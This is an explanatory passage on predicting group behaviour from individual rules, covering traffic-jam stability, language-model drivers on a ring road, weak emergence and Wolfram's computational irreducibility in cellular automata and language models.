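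(size of x / size of y)² = 1 / [1 + ω²(1/V′² − 2/(aV′)) + ω⁴/(aV′)²]

When the oscillation is slow, ω⁴ is tiny compared with ω² and we can ignore the last term. The follower then swings more than the leader if the expression multiplied by ω² is negative, which means 1/V′² < 2/(aV′), or

V′(h) > a/2

A jam develops because each driver overshoots and passes a slightly larger disturbance to the driver behind. If V is steep, a driver whose gap shrinks slightly aims for a much lower speed, and one who corrects slowly is still braking after the gap has reopened.

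On a ring, where every car follows another, the full calculation in *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem* (2008) gives the same threshold as the simple formula for very long waves and a higher one for shorter waves. The longest wave that fits on a ring of 22 cars grows only if the slope exceeds 0.51a, so the simple formula is nearly exact for that ring.

Bando and colleagues used a = 2.0 per second and a curve V fitted to Japanese motorways, whose steepest slope is 1.44 per second at a distance of 25 metres. This exceeds a/2 = 1.0, so uniform flow at that distance is unstable. A disturbance that repeats about every 12.6 seconds (ω = 0.5) grows by 2.4% from one car to the next and is ten times larger after 100 cars. If drivers corrected their speed twice as fast, the same disturbance would shrink to about a sixth of its size over those 100 cars. With a = 2.0, the slope is above 1.0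 only for distances between about 18 and 32 metres, or 31 to 56 cars per kilometre. Outside that range, speed changes less with distance, because cars in sparser traffic are already near full speed and cars in denser traffic crawl.

Simulations agree with formulas of this kind. *A Saturation-Based Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow Dynamics* (2025) derives a different threshold for a modified driving rule, and all six simulated cases behaved as that threshold predicts. But the road's layout matters as well as the driving rule. *Stability Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic and Granular Flow* shows that on an open road, uniform flow can recover from a local disturbance at densities where the same drivers on a ring road would form a jam.

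### Human drivers on a ring

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and other physicists published an experiment on a circular track with no junctions or bottlenecks. Twenty-two people drove around the 230-metre track with instructions to go at about 30 km/h and keep a safe distance (Qi and Guan, *Sustained Heterogeneity*, 2026). Traffic flowed evenly for roughly ten minutes before a jam formed by itself (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, 2009). The jam moved backwards around the track at about 20 km/h.

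This supports the idea behind the derivation, that jams need no outside cause. However, the motorway curve from Bando and colleagues would have wrongly forecast that traffic would crawl along evenly. With 22 cars on 230 metres, the average distance from one car to the next is 10.5 metres, where the curve gives a best speed of about 4 km/h and a slope of 0.40, well below the threshold of 1.0.

People on the track drove much faster at that distance than motorway drivers do, so they were following a different V. Even if the aggregate is correctly derived from a rule, the prediction can be false if the rule comes from a setting where the components respond differently. For language models, the equivalent mistake would be to measure a response function with one prompt and apply it to agents given a different one.

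### Language models in the driver's seat

Qi and Guan repeated the ring-road experiment in a simulation where the language model GLM-4-Flash drove all 22 cars. Every half second, the model received a car's speed, its distance from the car ahead, the difference between the two cars' speeds, and the last five seconds of these readings. It then wrote out its reasoning and gave a change in target speed. A conventional controller intervened to prevent collisions.

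Stop-and-go waves appeared again. The average speed was 5.44 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.12. When the conventional controller drove every car, the average was 7.81 and the standard deviation was below 0.001. The model's waves moved backwards at about 19 km/h, close to the figure for human drivers.

The model's written reasoning regularly covered speed, distance and safety, so reading it would not have alerted anyone that the model sometimes reached opposite conclusions in nearly identical situations. Ten seconds into one run, three neighbouring cars were travelling at 8.3 metres per second with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. The model slowed two of them slightly and sped up the third, which had the smallest gap. In 17.8% of the decision rounds in that run, at least one pair of cars in similar situations received opposite instructions.

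Qi and Guan replaced the language model with simpler drivers to find out what caused the waves. Random noise in the acceleration gave a variation of 0.157, and noise that persisted over time gave 0.366. Cars with different following distances, cars with delayed reactions and cars using one version of the optimal-velocity model stayed at or below 0.035. With the language model driving, the variation stayed between 1.97 and 2.18 as the temperature changed from 0.1 to 0.9. They conclude that they have found a new mechanism, sustained heterogeneity, in which small differences in the model's choices close some gaps between cars, the safety controller then brakes hard, and the braking spreads backwards.

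The waves are real, but the evidence for a new mechanism is weaker. Removing most of the safety controller raised the variation from 2.11 to 3.00, whereas it should have lowered the variation if the controller's hard braking were needed to amplify the differences.

An ordinary instability in the language model's average response could also explain the results. In the optimal-velocity model, the speeds and distances inside a fully developed jam depend only on the sensitivity a and the optimal-velocity function V, whatever disturbance started the jam. If GLM-4-Flash typically reacts too strongly or too late to a changing gap, any small difference would grow into the same kind of wave, and lowering the temperature would make little difference, as Qi and Guan found. They chose the curve for their optimal-velocity control themselves, so the control does not rule this out. A better test would be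 to measure GLM-4-Flash's average speed change for each combination of gap, speed and relative speed, then calculate whether a small oscillation grows from car to car.

The experiments also show how many such drivers it takes to jam a ring. With language models in 2 of the 22 cars and the conventional controller in the rest, traffic flowed freely in all three runs. Traffic jammed in 3 of 10 runs with 4 language models, in 6 of 11 with 5, and in all 10 with 6. Rings with fewer cars jammed only with more language models, about 9 of 18 cars or 11 of 14, and a ring with 10 cars never jammed even when language models drove all of them. The model began to cause jams at 50 to 60 cars per kilometre, compared with 80 to 90 for human drivers on a ring.

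### Fast substitutes for simulations

Simulating language-model agents is slow. Qi and Guan estimate that simulating five minutes of traffic with 22 model-driven cars takes 10 to 15 hours, because it requires 13,200 calls to the model. A common remedy in agent-based modelling is to train a statistical substitute, called a surrogate or an emulator. Researchers run the full simulation at many settings, record the aggregate result each time, and fit a regression or a neural network that predicts the result from the settings. The surrogate can then estimate the result for new settings almost instantly.

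A surrogate leaves out the agents altogether, unlike the fitted agents described earlier, which replace a single agent's responses and still simulate the encounters. A surrogate can be accurate between the settings the researchers sampled but badly wrong outside that range.

This is easy to check in Granovetter's riot model, because its equation gives the true final share of rioters. With an average threshold of 25%, that share is about 0.8% when the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, 1.7% when it is 11 and 4.0% when it is 12. The share slightly more than doubles each time, so a surrogate trained on these runs would probably predict 9 or 10% at 13, whereas the true share is nearly 100%.

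Adding runs above the jump would fix this error, but only for crowds with that average threshold. If the average were 30%, the jump would come at a standard deviation of about 15.7 instead of 12.2. A surrogate that still placed the jump at 12.2 would predict that almost everyone riots at a standard deviation of 14, when the true share is about 2.5%. The original runs don't show how far the jump will move, but anyone who has kept the rule r(t + 1) = F[r(t)] can recalculate its position in seconds.

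Qi and Guan had a similar problem with a simple formula for the share of language-model drivers needed to cause a jam. The formula depends on the number of cars, the spare distance between them, the size of the model's initial speed differences and how long those differences take to close a gap. They could not measure that time independently, so they chose the value that made the formula match the critical share for 22 cars, which is 0.23. The formula then gave 0.5 for 18 cars, which was about right. For 14 cars it gave 1.1, which implies that even a ring made up entirely of language-model drivers would not jam, but jams appeared at a share somewhere between 0.64 and 0.79. Qi and Guan suspect that the time needed to close a gap changes with the share of language-model drivers. They present the formula as a guide to which factors matter, not as a precise forecast.

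### When the rules were enough

Large groups are often easier to predict because chance events average out, as they did in the naming game, but this does not help when a group is exactly at a tipping point. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where people's thresholds, the share of the crowd they must see rioting before they join, are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. About half of these crowds would have no rioters or just one, because someone needed early in the chain is missing. Crowds of 10,000 would be no easier to predict. On average, 1% of their members would riot unprompted, and the next people to join need to see exactly 1% rioting, so about half of the crowds would fall short at the first step.

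The size of a simulation can also change its result, so extrapolating from small simulations is risky. When Qi and Guan doubled both the track length and the number of cars, keeping density the same, traffic was more stable.

In all of these models, the aggregate could be predicted when the calculation included the pattern of contact. Errors came from applying results from one arrangement to another, such as from a ring road to an open road or from a line of houses to a grid. A well-mixed population is convenient because the calculation doesn't need to specify who is in contact with whom.

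Differences between agents had a much larger effect in the riot than on the ring road. When Qi and Guan gave conventionally controlled cars a range of following distances, the average speed fell from 7.81 to 6.80 metres per second, but traffic stayed perfectly even. Each of those cars damps the disturbances it receives, so the effects of the differences never build up. In the riot, each new participant can set off another, and a single missing threshold stops the spread. Knowing whether the agents' responses enlarge or shrink a small disturbance is therefore more useful than knowing how much the agents differ.

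Near a tipping point, even a correct account of the rules may give only the probability of each outcome. With 5 language-model drivers among 22 cars, runs under the same rules split almost evenly between free flow and jams. With 2 or 6, all runs with the same number of these drivers ended the same way, and a rough account of the drivers would have been enough to predict the outcome.

Memory makes prediction more work, but it is still possible if the possible histories are few enough to measure, as they were in the two-word naming game. Learning is harder to account for. The rioters, residents and drivers in these models follow fixed rules, and the language models in the experiments kept fixed weights. If a company retrained its agents on their own interactions, a response function measured beforehand would no longer describe them. A prediction would then also require the rule for how training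 changes the agents, and the training data would come from the group's own behaviour.

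## Weak emergence: properties that can be derived only by simulation

Some aggregate properties of agent-based models can be found by a short calculation, such as the point at which evenly flowing traffic becomes unstable. For others, the only known method is to run the model. The philosopher Mark Bedau used this difference to define emergence in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation.

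### The parts of the definition

In the letter game, the system is the group of 24 agents, and its detailed state at any moment is the content of every agent's memory. The definition applies to properties of the group that consist entirely of these details, such as every memory containing only the letter M.

The micro-level rules determine how the parts change from one moment to the next. Here, those rules are the response function and the software that pairs the agents and updates their memories.

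The outside conditions are everything else that affects the outcome. In a closed system without chance, that is only the starting state. If parts enter or leave, those changes count too, and if the rules involve chance, Bedau also counts every chance event. In the letter game, the outside conditions therefore include the empty starting memories, the random pairings and the random draw behind every choice. Given all the outside conditions, a run can go only one way, so its outcome can be derived even though the agents choose at random.

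Deriving a property by simulation means applying the rules to the starting state, then to each resulting state in turn, and checking at each step whether the property is present. The work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one simulates. A later paper by Bedau, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, contrasts this with a short-cut derivation, such as a formula that gives the state at any future time directly. If a short cut exists, the property is not weakly emergent, even if no one has found the short cut.

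### Two patterns of five cells

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and otherwise it dies.

In a vertical line of three living cells, the top and bottom cells have one living neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells to its left and right each have three living neighbours, so they come alive, and the line is now horizontal. By the same reasoning, the next step makes it vertical again, so it will be vertical after any even number of steps, including a million.

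The glider is a pattern of five living cells. After four steps it has the same shape, one cell further along a diagonal. Since the rule is the same everywhere, a glider on an otherwise empty grid must repeat this forever. We can therefore work through four steps and calculate that after a million it will have moved 250,000 cells diagonally, without simulating the rest.

Another pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, instead expands irregularly, leaving debris and throwing off gliders. Some patterns grow forever, including "glider guns", which send out a new glider at regular intervals. The only known way to find out whether the R pentomino does is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles down, leaving still and blinking patterns that fit into an area of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau uses the end of its growth as his standard example of a weakly emergent property.

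The two patterns have the same number of cells and follow the same rule, so a simple rule does not guarantee a simple derivation. The same rule may also produce weak emergence in one case but not in another.

People can sometimes predict a weakly emergent property without deriving it. Bedau describes a variant of the game in which a cell needs exactly two living neighbours both to come alive and to survive. Nearly every starting pattern then grows into a chaotic mass that spreads across the grid. Anyone who has watched a few runs can predict the next one, but they do so from the earlier runs and not from the rule, so Bedau still classes the growth as weakly emergent. Likewise, someone who has seen 40 letter games end on M can reasonably expect M in the next one without deriving it from the agents.

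### Strong emergence

Many philosophers have meant something more radical by emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Even a being with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the parts could not deduce those truths. Explaining such a phenomenon would require new fundamental laws connecting the levels.

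The philosopher C. D. Broad defended a view of this kind in 1925. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Broad held that complete knowledge of the components "in isolation or in other wholes" would not be enough to deduce what a compound does. The view lost support soon afterwards, partly because quantum chemistry connected chemistry to physics. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Bedau considers the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and finds no working science that uses it.

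Strong emergence isn't needed to explain what groups of software agents do. Each message is computed from a prompt and a set of weights, and the program that passes messages between agents is also a computation. If the experimenters record every random draw and every outside input, they can in principle replay the run and get the same consensus or cascade. Chalmers treats gliders as a clear case of emergence that is *not* strong, because they follow from the rule and the starting pattern. A consensus among programs is not strongly emergent for the same reason. Contributions from users or from websites the agents visit don't change this, because they count as outside conditions. Chalmers's arguments about consciousness would apply to whether a group of models has experiences, but not to which letter the group plays.

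### Properties that merely add up

The philosopher William Wimsatt approaches emergence from the other side, by asking when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt (1997) proposes four conditions, and a property that fails any of them counts as emergent. Wimsatt later illustrated them with a chain of ideal amplifiers, each of which multiplies the strength of a signal by a fixed amount:

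1. **Parts can be swapped.** Amplifiers with factors of 2, 3 and 5 multiply the signal by 30 in any order.
2. **Size changes only the amount.** Adding an amplifier with a factor of 4 raises the total to 120, but the total is still the same kind of quantity.
3. **The whole can be taken apart and reassembled.** One can treat the first two amplifiers as a single unit with a factor of 6 and get the same answer.
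4. **The parts neither help nor hinder each other.** Each amplifier multiplies its input by the same factor whatever the others do.

The amplifiers' total is a product, so "adding up" need not mean literal addition. Wimsatt thinks very few properties meet all four conditions for every way of dividing a system into parts. Even the amplifiers fail the first condition if some are connected in parallel instead of in a single chain.

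Individual Llama 3.1 agents lean toward "straight", but groups of six or more lean toward "gay". This reversal makes a good test, where the property to derive is the group's lean, meaning the odds that it settles on each word.

In a well-mixed group of identical agents, the lean meets the first condition. Swapping two agents, along with their memories, would not change the odds, so the mean-field equation can count the agents in each state without tracking which is which. On a network, the condition can fail because an agent at a hub has more influence than one with few partners.

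The lean fails the other three conditions even in a well-mixed group. Going from four agents to six changes its direction as well as its strength. A group of 24 agents leans toward "gay", but if they were split into six groups of four that never met, none of the six would, so the lean of the whole is not a combination of the leans of the separated groups. The agents also affect each other, because every word an agent says enters its partner's memory and changes what the partner is likely to say next.

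By contrast, the number of agents whose first word is "gay" meets all four conditions. Each agent makes its first choice with an empty memory, so the other agents cannot affect it.

The group's lean is therefore emergent in Wimsatt's sense, but this does not make it weakly emergent in Bedau's. An electronic oscillator's behaviour is also emergent in Wimsatt's sense, since none of its components oscillates alone and they have to be connected in the right way, yet engineers can calculate its frequency from a formula. In the naming game, the mean-field equation similarly shows without any simulation that agreement on "straight" is unstable in a large group and agreement on "gay" is stable. Researchers still have to follow the equation forward in time to show that a large group starting with empty memories reaches agreement on "gay", but the work no longer grows with the number of agents. For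 one particular group of six, with its own list of random draws, the only known way to derive the outcome is to go through the encounters.

Whether "the bias" is weakly emergent depends on which property is meant. The stability of a convention in a large population can be derived without simulation, at least approximately, and the approximation improves as the population grows. But the course of a single small group may have to be simulated.

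### Is it only our ignorance?

The most common complaint about weak emergence is that it describes our knowledge rather than the world. A property could seem underivable without simulation just because nobody has been clever enough to derive it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* lists Wilson among the critics, for objecting in 2013 that weak emergence can be understood only as a fact about our knowledge.

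Chalmers accepts something like this for a different notion of weak emergence. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is *unexpected* given the lower-level principles, and in notes written in 1990 he called emergence a psychological property. By that definition, the reversed preference stopped being emergent for anyone who had studied the response table closely enough to expect it.

Bedau's definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has looked for them, and does not mention expectations. Bedau imagines a calculator vastly faster than any human or computer. It would calculate the fate of the R pentomino almost instantly, but it would still have to go through the 1,103 steps, because speed does not provide a shorter derivation. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) restates the idea in terms of explanation. A weakly emergent property has an explanation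 that cannot be compressed, so giving it requires following the local causes one after another, which Bedau calls "crawling the causal web".

According to Bedau, whether a property is weakly emergent does not depend on which methods mathematicians have found. If a new Newton discovered a short cut for deriving a property without simulation, we would learn that the property had never been weakly emergent.

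This is a consistent answer, but it makes claims of weak emergence hard to establish. Bedau concedes that he has no proof that the R pentomino lacks a short cut, and relies on nobody knowing of one. Such evidence has a mixed record. For decades, researchers ran Schelling's segregation model to learn how long its blocks would become, until Brandt and colleagues proved a limit for people living on a ring. Bedau lists traffic jams among the plausible cases of weak emergence, yet in the optimal-velocity model a few lines of algebra show when evenly flowing traffic will break down. The critics misread the definition, but in practice someone who calls a property weakly emergent is usually reporting that no short cut is known.

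Bedau accepts that some weak emergence has little to do with any real structure at the level of the whole. Suppose a messy pattern in the Game of Life sends out six evenly spaced gliders by chance. The full explanation is the combined history of the individual cells, and we study the stream of gliders as a whole only because that history is too complicated to follow. If a glider gun sends out the same six gliders, that history is not the full explanation, because the gun would have produced them under many other arrangements of the surrounding cells. Bedau argues that such robust patterns exist in the world and not just in our descriptions of it. The Llama 3.1 groups resemble the gun, since all 40 ended on M despite different random draws. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet group that ends on Q, as a minority did, is closer to the accidental stream.

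### Does it cover too much?

The definition also covers many uninteresting properties. Countless arbitrary facts about the Game of Life seem to require simulation, and even a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is the norm in complex systems, and that scientists have to find the few weakly emergent properties worth studying. In a group of language models, the exact order in which the agents switch letters may be as weakly emergent as their eventual agreement, but it is of little interest. The fact that a group's behaviour is weakly emergent is therefore not by itself a reason to think it important or dangerous.

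The boundary is not sharp either. Bedau describes a scale. At the weaker end are properties that have a shortcut in principle but that people must simulate in practice. In the middle is the standard case, where simulation is the only way to derive the property and is short enough to run. At the stronger end, the simulation is infinite or too long to run. The behaviour of thousands of agents that write freely to each other for months could be at that end, at least for present-day computers.

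Others object that weak emergence is too weak to count as emergence, since anyone with complete information can predict a weakly emergent property. Bedau replies that this is prediction in an unusual sense. Forecasting the R pentomino's behaviour means simulating it and observing the result. If chance is involved, the forecaster also needs to know every random event in advance, and nobody has that information except when replaying a recorded run.

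### What the word should mean for language models

Language-model researchers usually use "emergent" in another sense, to describe an ability that small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. On a test of three-digit addition, for example, models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% respectively. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in a score, however surprising, is not evidence of emergence. Some of these jumps become gradual improvements when the test is scored differently.

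They want to reserve the word for cases where a system has reorganised so that a new, shorter description predicts what it does and screens off the details. Screening off means that someone who knows the new variables gains nothing by also knowing the old ones. For instance, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and mass without following any molecules. For a language model, this would require finding coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain its performance without reference to individual weights and activations.

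Their best-known candidate is a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. Even this case is uncertain, because another study described what the network had learned as a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues hold trained systems to a higher standard because training adjusts every component separately. Unlike the properties of a crystal, a property that training has in effect programmed into a network did not arise by itself.

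Krakauer and colleagues make their argument about single models, but their standard is easy to apply to groups. It requires a short description of the whole, whereas Bedau's standard for weak emergence requires that there be no short route from the parts to the whole. In the majority-following experiment, the margin between the two opinions was enough to predict what most models would do next, regardless of which agents held which opinion. That looks like emergence by the first standard. But the equation m = tanh(βm) gives the margin at which the group settles, so the margin is not weakly emergent by Bedau's standard. The R pentomino meets only Bedau's standard, since there is no known short cut through its 1,103 steps and no simpler description of them. The spreading mass in the variant of the Game of Life seems to meet both standards, since a simple law describes its behaviour and there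 is no known way to derive the details from the rule except by simulation.

### What follows for circuits

If a property of a group of language models is weakly emergent relative to the members' circuits, it is still determined by those circuits together with the rules for how the models interact, the starting state and the random draws. Weak emergence is therefore no evidence that anything besides the models and their arrangement helps produce the property.

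Even a complete and correct account of every circuit would give a researcher no shorter way to derive a weakly emergent property than simulating the group. The researcher would have to compute each agent's response, update the prompts, and repeat this for as long as the real group would run. Better interpretability would not shorten the process, because its length does not come from gaps in what we know about the circuits.

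The choice of circuits as the parts matters because, as Bedau notes, a property can be weakly emergent relative to one choice of parts but not another. Simulating the naming game from a response table takes much less computation than recomputing every activation in every encounter. But the table does not reduce the number of encounters, so a property could still be weakly emergent relative to the agents.

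Knowledge of circuits could also reveal a short cut. Suppose researchers found a circuit that computes only the margin between two opinions and ignores everything else in a list of votes. They would then know that a simple curve describes the agent's responses to all such lists, including untested ones, and the group's final state might follow from an equation like the one above. If it did, the final state would never have been weakly emergent by Bedau's definition. Having to simulate a group now is therefore a poor reason to stop studying its members' circuits, unless someone can prove that no short cut exists.

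## Computational irreducibility: when there is no shortcut

Bedau had no proof that the R pentomino lacks a short cut, but there was already a general argument that many systems lack one. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) observes that a short cut works only if the forecaster's calculation is more sophisticated than the system's own. Every calculation has to run on a computer, which is itself a physical system. If the system being forecast can do anything a computer can do, no calculation is more sophisticated than its own, and the only way to learn its future is to run it or watch it. Wolfram called this computational irreducibility: no method finds the system's later state with much less work than running it.

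Wolfram's thesis is that computational irreducibility is common in nature, and that "computational reducibility may well be the exception rather than the rule". In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he suspects the same of human trains of thought. If the thesis also holds for groups of language models, knowing every circuit would not let anyone predict a group's behaviour faster than by running it, so it matters how much of the thesis has been proved.

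### Three rules

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, which are grids of cells that all follow the same rule. The simplest kind is a single row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives the next colour for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule is named by reading its eight next colours as a binary number.

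| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Suppose the first row has a single black cell at position 0. Its influence spreads one place left or right at each step, and a later cell is black if an odd number of paths lead to it. A path that reaches position x after t steps must have gone right (t + x)/2 times, so the number of paths is the binomial coefficient

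C(t, (t + x)/2)

and the cell is black when this number is odd. If t + x is odd, no path gets there and the cell is white. At step 6 and position 2, a path has four moves to the right and two to the left. There are C(6, 4) = 15 such paths, so the cell is black.

The same formula works for much later steps. At step 1,000 and position 40, the number of paths is C(1000, 520), which has about 300 digits, but we only need to know whether it is odd. By a nineteenth-century theorem, C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000, so the cell is black. Simulating the automaton would take about a million cell updates, whereas this method compares ten pairs of digits. It also works for other starting rows, because the patterns from separate black cells add up, with two blacks on the same cell making white.

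### Rule 30 in 2026

Rule 30 makes a cell black if exactly one of two conditions holds. The first is that its left neighbour is black, and the second is that the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Because of the "or" in the second condition, we can no longer find the pattern from several black cells by adding up the patterns each would produce alone. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a triangle whose middle column looks like a series of coin tosses, and for many years the software Mathematica used Rule 30 to generate random integers.

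Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about the middle column of the Rule 30 pattern: whether it ever starts repeating, whether the two colours are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least about n steps of work. The first billion cells show no repetition, but the column could still start repeating later. The third question is about shortcuts. Even if the answer is yes, there could be a method faster than direct simulation, which takes about n² cell updates to reach row n.

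Mathematicians made some progress in 2026 but did not answer any of the three questions. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proved that no column ever settles on one colour if the first row has at least one but only finitely many black cells. If the middle column stayed white forever, the first-row cells to its right would determine every first-row cell to its left, and beyond some point every second cell on the left would have to be black, which is impossible with finitely many black cells. Condrey leaves open whether a column could eventually alternate between the colours or repeat a longer sequence.

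*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) excludes some very simple shortcuts for Rule 30. A machine that reads the binary digits of the step number, starting from the last, would need at least 8,191 internal states to give the colour of the middle cell at that step. For Rule 90, two states are enough, because the middle cell is white in every row after the first. A larger machine or a different kind of method could still exist for Rule 30.

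The project site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* listed all three prize questions as open in October 2026. It also describes parts of the triangle that are easy to predict, because every diagonal line of cells parallel to the right edge repeats with a period that is a power of two. This doesn't help with the middle column, which crosses onto a new diagonal at every row, and by the 54th diagonal the period is already 4,194,304 rows. So only some questions about Rule 30 have a known shortcut.

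### What universality proves about Rule 110

Under Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both neighbours are black. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule can carry out any computation, which is a stronger property than looking random. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives an explicit method for translating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row. The row has a central pattern with one repeating pattern to its left and another to its right. As the automaton runs, moving structures collide in ways that reproduce the machine's steps.

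Cook's construction seemed to need exponentially more steps than the machine it imitated. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that a polynomial number is enough, which makes predicting Rule 110 P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input size. It includes simulating a row of n cells for n steps. "Complete" means that every other problem in P can be efficiently rewritten as a question about Rule 110.

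Some problems in P become much faster when many processors share the work. Half a million processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The class of problems with this kind of speed-up is called NC. If Rule 110 belonged to NC, so would everything in P. Rule 110 therefore has no such speed-up if P is larger than NC, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) is too strong when it says that finding the state of a cell in Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts.

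Even without unproved assumptions, we can prove that Rule 110 has no shortcut as powerful as Rule 90's. By the time hierarchy theorem, some long computations cannot be drastically shortened. Rule 110 can carry out those computations with only a polynomial increase in steps. So no method can find Rule 110's state at step t, for every starting row, with work that grows only as a power of the number of digits in t.

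More modest shortcuts remain possible. Figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 takes on the order of t² log t steps to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. If we ignore the logarithm, a program of 1,000 steps takes about a million steps of Rule 110. A method that reached the millionth row with the work of 1,000 steps would be a thousandfold shortcut for Rule 110, but it would be no faster than running the original program directly. Being able to run any program therefore does not prove that a system is irreducible in the strict sense.

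*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) notes that computational irreducibility lacked a robust formal definition. It proposes that a system is irreducible if its nth state cannot be computed without following approximately the same path as computing all the earlier ones. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) treats irreducibility as a property of a system together with a model of computation, so a system may look irreducible on one kind of machine and take fewer steps on another.

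### From running programs to unanswerable questions

Universality has firmer consequences for questions with no time limit. They come from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. The argument has three steps:

1. No program can answer this correctly for every program. If one could, we could write a program that asks it about itself and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong.
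2. In a universal system, we can translate any program into a starting state so that some recognisable event happens if and only if the program stops.
3. A general method for telling whether that event ever happens would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. The question is undecidable.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) points out that Rule 110 has no built-in way of stopping, so the event we try to predict has to be a pattern in the row. One undecidable question is whether, given the middle part of the starting row, a certain pattern F will ever appear. We can run the automaton and look for F, but if it has not appeared after a billion steps, we may not know whether to keep waiting.

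This is a statement about all starting rows together. An entirely white row, for example, stays white under Rule 110, so F will clearly never appear in it.

An automaton with a finite number of cells must eventually repeat an earlier state, so we can always determine its fate by running it long enough. However, Wolfram notes that for a universal automaton this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The time needed presumably grows faster than any power of the number of cells, so predicting the fate of a finite system can still be infeasible in practice.

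### Games, language models and magnets

Mathematicians have extended the universality argument to several systems of interacting parts. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) proves that a network with simple threshold rules can imitate Rule 110, and therefore any computer. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved something similar about learners in a game. They studied the replicator equation

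dx_i/dt = x_i [(Ax)_i − xᵀAx]

Here x_i is the share of a population that plays strategy i, or the probability that one learner plays it. The table A lists each strategy's payoff against each other strategy. The first term in the brackets is the payoff of strategy i against the current mix, and the second is the average payoff, so a strategy spreads when it does better than average.

The proof begins with equations from the mathematics of fluids that describe a point moving on a 17-dimensional sphere. Other researchers had shown that the point's path can simulate a universal computer. Andrade and colleagues moved these equations into a space where all the quantities are positive, then used an earlier result to turn them into the replicator equation of a particular game. Questions such as whether the strategies ever reach a given region are therefore undecidable, and Andrade and colleagues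 include convergence to an equilibrium among them. They think this makes equilibrium a doubtful goal for learning systems.

The theorem is correct, but I think it has little bearing on whether an ordinary group will settle down. The equations contain polynomials of degree 58 in 18 variables. A polynomial of that size can have around 10¹⁷ terms. These may have far fewer, but the game needs more strategies than there are distinct terms. The construction also stores the computer's unlimited memory in a fixed number of quantities, which requires unlimited precision, whereas shares in a population of 1,000 agents come in steps of 0.001. When learning proceeds in separate rounds instead of continuously, Andrade and colleagues could show only that it simulates computers with bounded running times, and they leave the unlimited case open.

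Language models can run arbitrary programs much more directly. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory it could read and write. With a fixed set of prompts and no change to its weights, the model exactly reproduced a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) finds the external memory unnecessary, because a model's ordinary token-by-token text generation is enough.

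Schuurmans also showed that what a model can compute depends on its memory. A model that chooses its output without randomness and reads only a limited length of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so it can do no more than a finite-state machine. An agent that can write to files without limit does not have this restriction, and no general method can determine whether it will ever take a given action.

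But undecidability can arise with only one agent. If it prevented circuits from accounting for behaviour, it would do so even for a single model with a notebook. It also applies to ordinary software, whose programmers cannot decide every question about it even with the complete source code. They can still predict most programs they write because they don't design them to be unpredictable.

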